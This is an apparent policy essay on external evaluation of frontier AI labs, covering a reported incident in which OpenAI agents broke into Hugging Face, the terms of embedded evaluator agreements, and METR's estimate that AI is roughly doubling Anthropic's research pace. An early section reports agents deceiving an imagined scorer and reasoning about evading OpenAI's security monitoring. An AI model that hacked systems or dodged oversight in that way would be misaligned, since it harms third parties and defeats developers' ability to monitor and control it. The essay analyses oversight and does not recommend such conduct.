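- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
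- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first and third do not apply because nobody is known to have been hurt. The second does not apply because the harm from the breach was far below what the law counts as catastrophic.

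The fourth is arguable. The test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not cover the incident. Agents also often reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated security checks. But most of their deception targeted an imagined scorer, and OpenAI could argue that the incident did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge that risk in its own model, so the law did not clearly require OpenAI to report.

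The public would not have learned much from a required report anyway. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and does not require companies to admit outside investigators. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident also depend on harm that has already occurred, so a model's break-in at another company can fall outside those three if nobody is hurt.

### Whether a limited inquiry is better than none

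OpenAI had no legal duty to admit outside investigators, so the realistic alternative in July was probably OpenAI's account alone. The investigators published four weeks after agreeing terms, and their report contains far more of the models' reasoning than OpenAI's does. Much of it is unflattering to the company. A slower inquiry might also have lost some sources, since OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, by early October.

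The investigators' freedom to describe the inquiry's limits also gave them some leverage. In early August, OpenAI chose to go ahead with incomplete data and let them disclose the gap, because assembling everything they had asked for would take too long. After their draft showed how large the gap was, the company provided a much better set of transcripts.

The case against such inquiries is that readers may think the company received more scrutiny than it did. The outside experts did not assess OpenAI's decision to let the tests continue in June or the restart on July 7, and they could not examine the two employees' earlier warnings about poor monitoring. Someone who hears that independent experts investigated the breach could easily assume that they had covered these decisions. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but the public has only the company's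 own account of those mistakes.

OpenAI's goodwill also mattered. METR acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but investigators with a legal right of access would not have had to worry about future invitations.

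On balance, the inquiry was worth having. It provides good evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but none that OpenAI behaved responsibly. It would have done harm if it had replaced a fuller investigation, but members of Congress were still pressing OpenAI about its monitoring in October. Companies have since promised some evaluators deeper access. OpenAI could still let a second group analyse the same transcripts with another company's model, which would show how much the findings depended on GPT-5.6 Sol.

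## Evaluators with employee-level access

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw only the data the company gave them. On September 12, 2026, less than three weeks after their report came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators far better terms. The agreements the two companies have made since fall short of those promises, mostly in what evaluators may publish and whom they may talk to.

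### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. He named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. This access was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and he called it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) adds that the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

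Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

"Employee-like" is a loose term, because a salesperson and a safety researcher at the same company can have very different access. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk-assessment teams is more precise, so outsiders can more easily tell whether the company has kept its word.

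Evaluators had good reasons to want to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have prevented the Hugging Face breach by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model cannot check this.

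OpenAI soon published its own expectations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the company can retrain the model before readers hear of a problem, readers also need to know how serious the problem was in the original version.

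On September 29, the companies made a further promise at the White House, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, including external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Basu (2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

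In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The question is still good, because an audit is worth little if the audited company decides who counts as independent. A promise of an external audit is also weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since an auditor can complete an audit without ever reading an internal message, and this difference became important in November.

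### The Forum's conditions

More than 100 people signed an open letter on September 18 about what evaluators would need. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

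1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and can publish their findings, evidence and terms. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
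4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on funding even after they publish such conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories disagree about many other things. Arvind Narayanan, who argued in 2024 that industry leaders knew little more than anyone else, signed alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*. They can agree on the conditions because both would gain from better evidence, whichever of their views it supports.

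The fourth condition is the hardest to enforce. A contract can stop a company from suing an evaluator, but it can't easily require the company to invite the evaluator back. METR's investigators admitted to worrying about future invitations when they wrote up the Hugging Face breach.

Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed a stricter timetable of continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. An evaluator who is at the company all year can see how managers react to bad news in the week before a launch, which a visitor on a fixed project may miss.

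### The dispute over publication

By early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for much more control than their leaders had described. Reuters' sources said both companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both still wanted strict control over publication as of October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

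Anthropic replied that evaluators it has already worked with choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms until those firms know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

A right of approval is far stronger than a right of redaction because it lets a company prevent publication altogether, whereas redactions leave gaps that readers can see. Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with its promise to give up editorial control. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but the company could correct those by publishing a reply. They are also the most likely to notice what staff and familiar evaluators take for granted.

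The companies' worry about secrets is genuine and has no easy solution. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors would want to know how much computing power a training run used, but that figure is also among the best evidence of why a model improved. METR had accepted a similar compromise earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report*, letting the participating companies approve which non-public information it could disclose.

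The negotiators discussed two other safeguards. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent leaks, but a worried engineer is unlikely to speak frankly in front of a colleague from another department. The other was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. If the ban covered only individuals, a large organisation could send different people to each company. If it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could compare the two from the inside.

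Reuters also saw a contract stating that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. If so, at least some companies can accept terms much closer to the September pledges.

### What the agreements allow

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had said in the announcement that this was not how it should work. The Forum's conditions permit payment as long as it does not depend on the findings. But if Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can refuse to approve reports from an evaluator it pays, which is a poor basis for an independent opinion. Accenture could also fail the Forum's test on other business if it has large contracts with Anthropic.

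Anthropic also has agreements with METR, which spent eleven weeks inside the company, and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The Forum counts both evaluators among the early adopters of AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal activity). The table compares the main terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

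| Evaluator | Scope | Access and payment | What the company may redact | Right to disclose redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data, including figures on computing power and staffing | Non-public information | Yes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on the conclusions |
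| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal activity | Confidential information | For large cuts, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information | For large cuts, under OpenAI's stated practice |
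| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR has the most freedom to follow its own leads. Within the chosen training run, it can set its priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to stick to seven agreed questions. It can also look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run beforehand, so METR might miss a problem in another run.

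The most damaging restriction is in Transluce's agreement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. Staff warnings in November were about such models. If Transluce's public report contains nothing alarming about the model, readers won't be able to tell whether it is harmless or dangerous, because Transluce would have to omit the results either way. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see the results.

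Transluce can also appeal to that committee if OpenAI denies it access or makes redactions that Transluce considers unfair. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The list is a useful protection because if OpenAI refused to hand over a particular set of transcripts without explanation, readers would know what to investigate.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI tightly limits its evaluators' conversations with employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An unapproved employee therefore could not bring Apollo a warning like the one two colleagues gave executives before the Hugging Face breach without OpenAI finding out.

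Apollo may publish what approved staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. The rule protects readers from office gossip. But where no log exists, OpenAI can keep the substance of an embarrassing remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

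### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and praised OpenAI's choice of partners, since nobody had forced the company to admit anyone. But he argued that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, which he thought plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge to the Accord's weaker promises, though he hoped the pilots would lead to something better.

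OpenAI describes the access more modestly than Altman does. It says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, called this "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

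Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was much too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators actually seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired in the autumn, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

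The critics' main point does not depend on the word of Korbak, who has an obvious grievance. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is very clear evidence, because Transluce had every reason to describe a new partner's terms generously. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is similarly careful, with "towards" in its title and "scoped rules of access" in its text. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had written that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

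Apollo had reasons to sign anyway. Six of its people can examine training as it happens, and they will have four months for the work, whereas some evaluators of earlier models had days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. But if Apollo had refused to start until the terms were right, OpenAI might have had no evaluators, or less demanding ones.

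The pilots are also short by GovAI's standard of continuous work. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce and OpenAI plan broader and deeper access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If OpenAI means the pilots as a step towards Altman's pledge, the follow-up agreement should at least let Transluce publish something about internal-only models.

### Who gets chosen

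Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and each Transluce staff member who comes to OpenAI's offices also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, though a company could use "confidentiality" to exclude someone with a record of awkward disclosures.

How much a clean report should reassure outsiders depends on the evaluator. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious flaw. A strict evaluator would report 80% of such flaws and a lenient one only 30%, and each would wrongly report a flaw in 10% of sound systems. A clean report from the strict evaluator lowers the outsider's estimate to 18%, while one from the lenient evaluator lowers it only to 44%. A company that wants a clean report is more likely to get it from the lenient evaluator, so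 readers who can't tell the two apart should be cautious. METR and Apollo have each published unflattering results about OpenAI, which is some evidence that they are closer to the strict end.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the network of investors, companies and charities that the evaluators come from. Many Forum members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and an investor's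 climate charity paid for the inspectors.

A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in AEF-1. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also cannot prevent an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited to the next evaluation. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company and offers him a job at four times his salary while he is still assessing it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could address some of these problems. But a cooling-off period would not remove the incentive of future access, because the evaluator wants to keep evaluating the company.

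Goodfire is an example of how close an evaluator's commercial ties to a lab can be. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but it is awkward for an evaluator to publish bad news about a company that has tried to buy it.

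Bak-Coleman's first essay identifies no finding that these ties distorted, and the ties do not all favor the same conclusion. A donor with shares in an AI company may prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears that AI will kill everyone may prefer an alarming one. But Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators. A fair test of that, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a possible conflict. Evaluators could let readers apply this test by publishing those details with every report.

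Shared backgrounds also make agreement among evaluators less informative. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. If all four of OpenAI's evaluators reached the same conclusion, readers could not assume that these were four independent opinions. Goldman made the same point about experts who learn from the same source.

They may also ask similar questions. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, the subjects that matter most to people who fear losing control of AI. A sceptic might instead want to test how much human help a supposedly autonomous model had received, and a civil rights researcher might look for discrimination in how it treats users. Neither kind of critic has an agreement with OpenAI. Four organisations with overlapping interests therefore don't satisfy the Forum's second condition, on different viewpoints,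 very well. By Longino's reasoning, they may also leave their shared assumptions unexamined.

### Making audits compulsory

Everything in these agreements depends on the companies' continued consent. Illinois has taken a step away from that with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationally. A company that is legally required to have an evaluator can't respond to a harsh report by having none. It can still switch to a gentler one if it does the hiring, as it presumably will in Illinois.

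To get round this, Anthropic has proposed a framework, described by The Decoder, under which developers of the most capable models would have six months to hire an outside evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers would prevent "evaluator shopping", or looking for the most lenient one. Being hired by a developer is itself a financial tie, but paying evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to, as Brundage has suggested for audits, would solve that problem. Anthropic's own arrangement with Faculty would not meet the framework's requirement. The company might answer that it wants a law because a developer that accepts stricter terms alone takes a commercial risk that its rivals avoid.

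In November, Amodei (2026) returned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a set of principles. His first essay had already cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In both cases the inspectors work for a regulator, so the bank or plant owner does not choose them, pay their salaries or decide whether they may return.

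## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic, rather than a regulator, invited METR to review internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models help to build better models might improve them faster and faster. On November 5, 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative.

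### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their time was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic shared internal data that included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that this was more data than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

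METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so its view of what they can do depends on scores that Anthropic produced. If Anthropic staff had given newer models more attempts at each problem than older ones, the newer models would have looked better than they were. METR could have discovered this only from records or interviews.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Amodei had just called on the industry that autumn to slow its work on capabilities so that safety could catch up, so an outside estimate of the split would have helped readers judge whether Anthropic's own use of computing power matched his advice.

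### An index of capability

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to put models of very different strength on one scale. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The index instead treats each score as the result of a model's capability, C, and a test's difficulty, D:

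expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

The number s measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can fit the formula to many models and tests at once, which lets them compare two models that never took the same test.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At the new pace, they would rise in one year by nearly as much as they would have in two years at the old pace.

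Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which accounts for noise in the data but not for uncertainty about the method. When METR varied the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the true figure is around 2, but would not be surprised by something nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a poor guide to its progress. The first explanation favours 1.4 and the second favours 1.9. At 1.4, Anthropic made about 17 months of progress in the past year, and at 1.9 about 23.

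The newest models also score so high on many of the tests that a tiny difference in score implies a large difference in capability. By the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% is almost 18 times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a few mislabelled questions can distort the result. The tests consist of well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks progress on messier work.

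Access to internal models visibly changed this measurement. With those models included, the results no longer fit a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Someone who looked only at released models could argue for that account, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had estimated about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

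### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

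AI can speed up research a great deal without replacing the researchers. In fact, it must speed up their work by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If growth in computing power stays the same, better methods have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If the two sources used to contribute equally, for example, methods must now contribute three times as much (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2).
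2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, methods improve with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra takes a speedup in methods of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as fast.

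Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times from internal models. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are bad at estimating speedups. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Public data had also suggested an acceleration, but a smaller one. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed. Cotra's first two steps, run backwards, imply that when researchers' output doubles, methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. An outsider could therefore have accepted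 Kwa's minimum and still expected only a mild acceleration.

Some well-informed people did expect roughly that. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their surprise puzzled him, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks earlier. An outsider who believed the companies would have come close to METR's answer. But many outsiders had good reasons not to believe a company's account of its own progress, and an evaluator's measurement gave them better evidence.

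### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models the company had in mid-July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was much less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

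METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess. But a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97, and nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The omission also mattered because 2 is the number at which Anthropic's own rules apply. As Cotra explains, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions:

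- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- It is plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, not growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its companion review, also published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had privately written something close to this about the factor of 2, so on this point METR's access mainly made public a doubt that the company already had.

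That same week, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it already had. METR's estimate doesn't quite settle whether it has, because the policy refers to overall capabilities, while the index covers well-specified tasks. The policy also uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, so if part of the period before October 2025 was faster than the average, the true ratio is below 1.9. If AI was already helping noticeably in that period, the ratio is higher. Anthropic has the data to test both possibilities, and it also decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

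### What Anthropic removed

METR used its right to disclose redactions to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. The table below compares the evidence for three of METR's conclusions, based on Cotra's and Mowshowitz's accounts.

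| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | The index estimates and how they vary with the method | A wide range of other supporting evidence |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | The estimate | METR's reasons for it |
| No clear bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

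Readers can therefore dispute the estimate of 1.9, because they know how it changes under other assumptions, but they can do little more than accept or reject the 80%. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because if AI development is dangerously fast, helping competitors catch up makes the danger worse. Even a number can help them by showing how much improvement is possible. But the same information is commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about profit would have removed much of the same text and could have given the same reason. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. OpenAI made the opposite choice that month when it published its log-perplexity figures,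 knowing that competitors would learn from them.

The hidden evidence is also hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Additional readers are more useful when evidence is this ambiguous than when it is clear. Other experts might have looked at the same figures and arrived at 50% instead of 80%, or found a bottleneck that METR missed.

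### The October review

Sixteen days earlier, METR had published a review of another part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued, among other things, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent disaster if a model did misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the company was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

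Some of METR's doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

The two assessments are more worrying when considered together. If the July models were safe largely because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens as models become more capable. METR soon estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate.

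Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the private risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The November assessment was far deeper and lost most of its best evidence to redaction. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been, because a company that shows evaluators less also has less to remove from their review.

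### Trusting evaluators instead of employees

In both assessments, private evidence affected what skilled outsiders believed. They had the training to judge Anthropic's claims before they arrived but lacked the data. This supports the insiders' argument that critics without access are missing something important, but it does little to put those critics on an equal footing. A professor who doubted Anthropic's employees in July because nobody could check their claims has much the same problem with METR's 80%.

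METR might reply that trusting an evaluator is still better than trusting an employee because their interests differ. An Anthropic engineer may own shares in a company that was about to sell stock to the public, whereas METR's staff gain nothing directly from a higher or lower estimate. METR has also contradicted the company. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and that the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. By Goldman's reasoning, an evaluator who only repeated what the company said would have added nothing, but METR clearly does more.

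METR's interests are partly tied to Anthropic's, however. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. These pressures would more likely soften METR's complaints about secrecy than inflate its estimate of the speedup. The estimate was also higher than the team had expected, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

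METR can also tell readers how far a finding depends on hidden evidence. In its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions. That November, it said that most of its best evidence was missing. Readers can therefore reasonably trust the earlier report more. Employees who warn about unreleased models rarely give the public this kind of information, partly because their contracts may forbid them to describe what they are leaving out.

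This advantage helps only people who read the caveats, and commentators soon dropped them. Two weeks later, Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR attributed "almost all" of the acceleration to AI on the basis of redacted evidence. METR had said "perhaps" 80% and called the judgement substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR had offered it more loosely, as the values that would not surprise it. Neither error is serious alone, but readers cannot check the evidence, so an estimate can easily come to seem more certain each time someone repeats it.

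Professional forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also relied on METR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone, about what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expected that, unless developers deliberately slowed down, AI would probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have AIs do its research without humans than have the best human team do it without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

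METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The calculation is also sensitive to choices that outsiders can't examine. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2 lowers the estimated AI speedup to about 1.3.

By mid-November, METR, Cotra, Mowshowitz, Linch and the AI Futures Project had all publicly warned that AI was speeding up its own development. The other four added arguments and some public data, but they relied for internal evidence on one small METR team's reading of figures from one company, so the five warnings were not independent findings. If METR misjudged how much of the acceleration came from AI, the others could repeat the mistake without being careless.

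A second team with the same access would help more than further commentary on METR's report. It should form its own estimate before reading METR's, because people who know an earlier estimate tend to give a similar one. If it put AI's share at 75%, outsiders would have much more reason to believe METR. An estimate of 30% would show them that the evidence allows very different readings.

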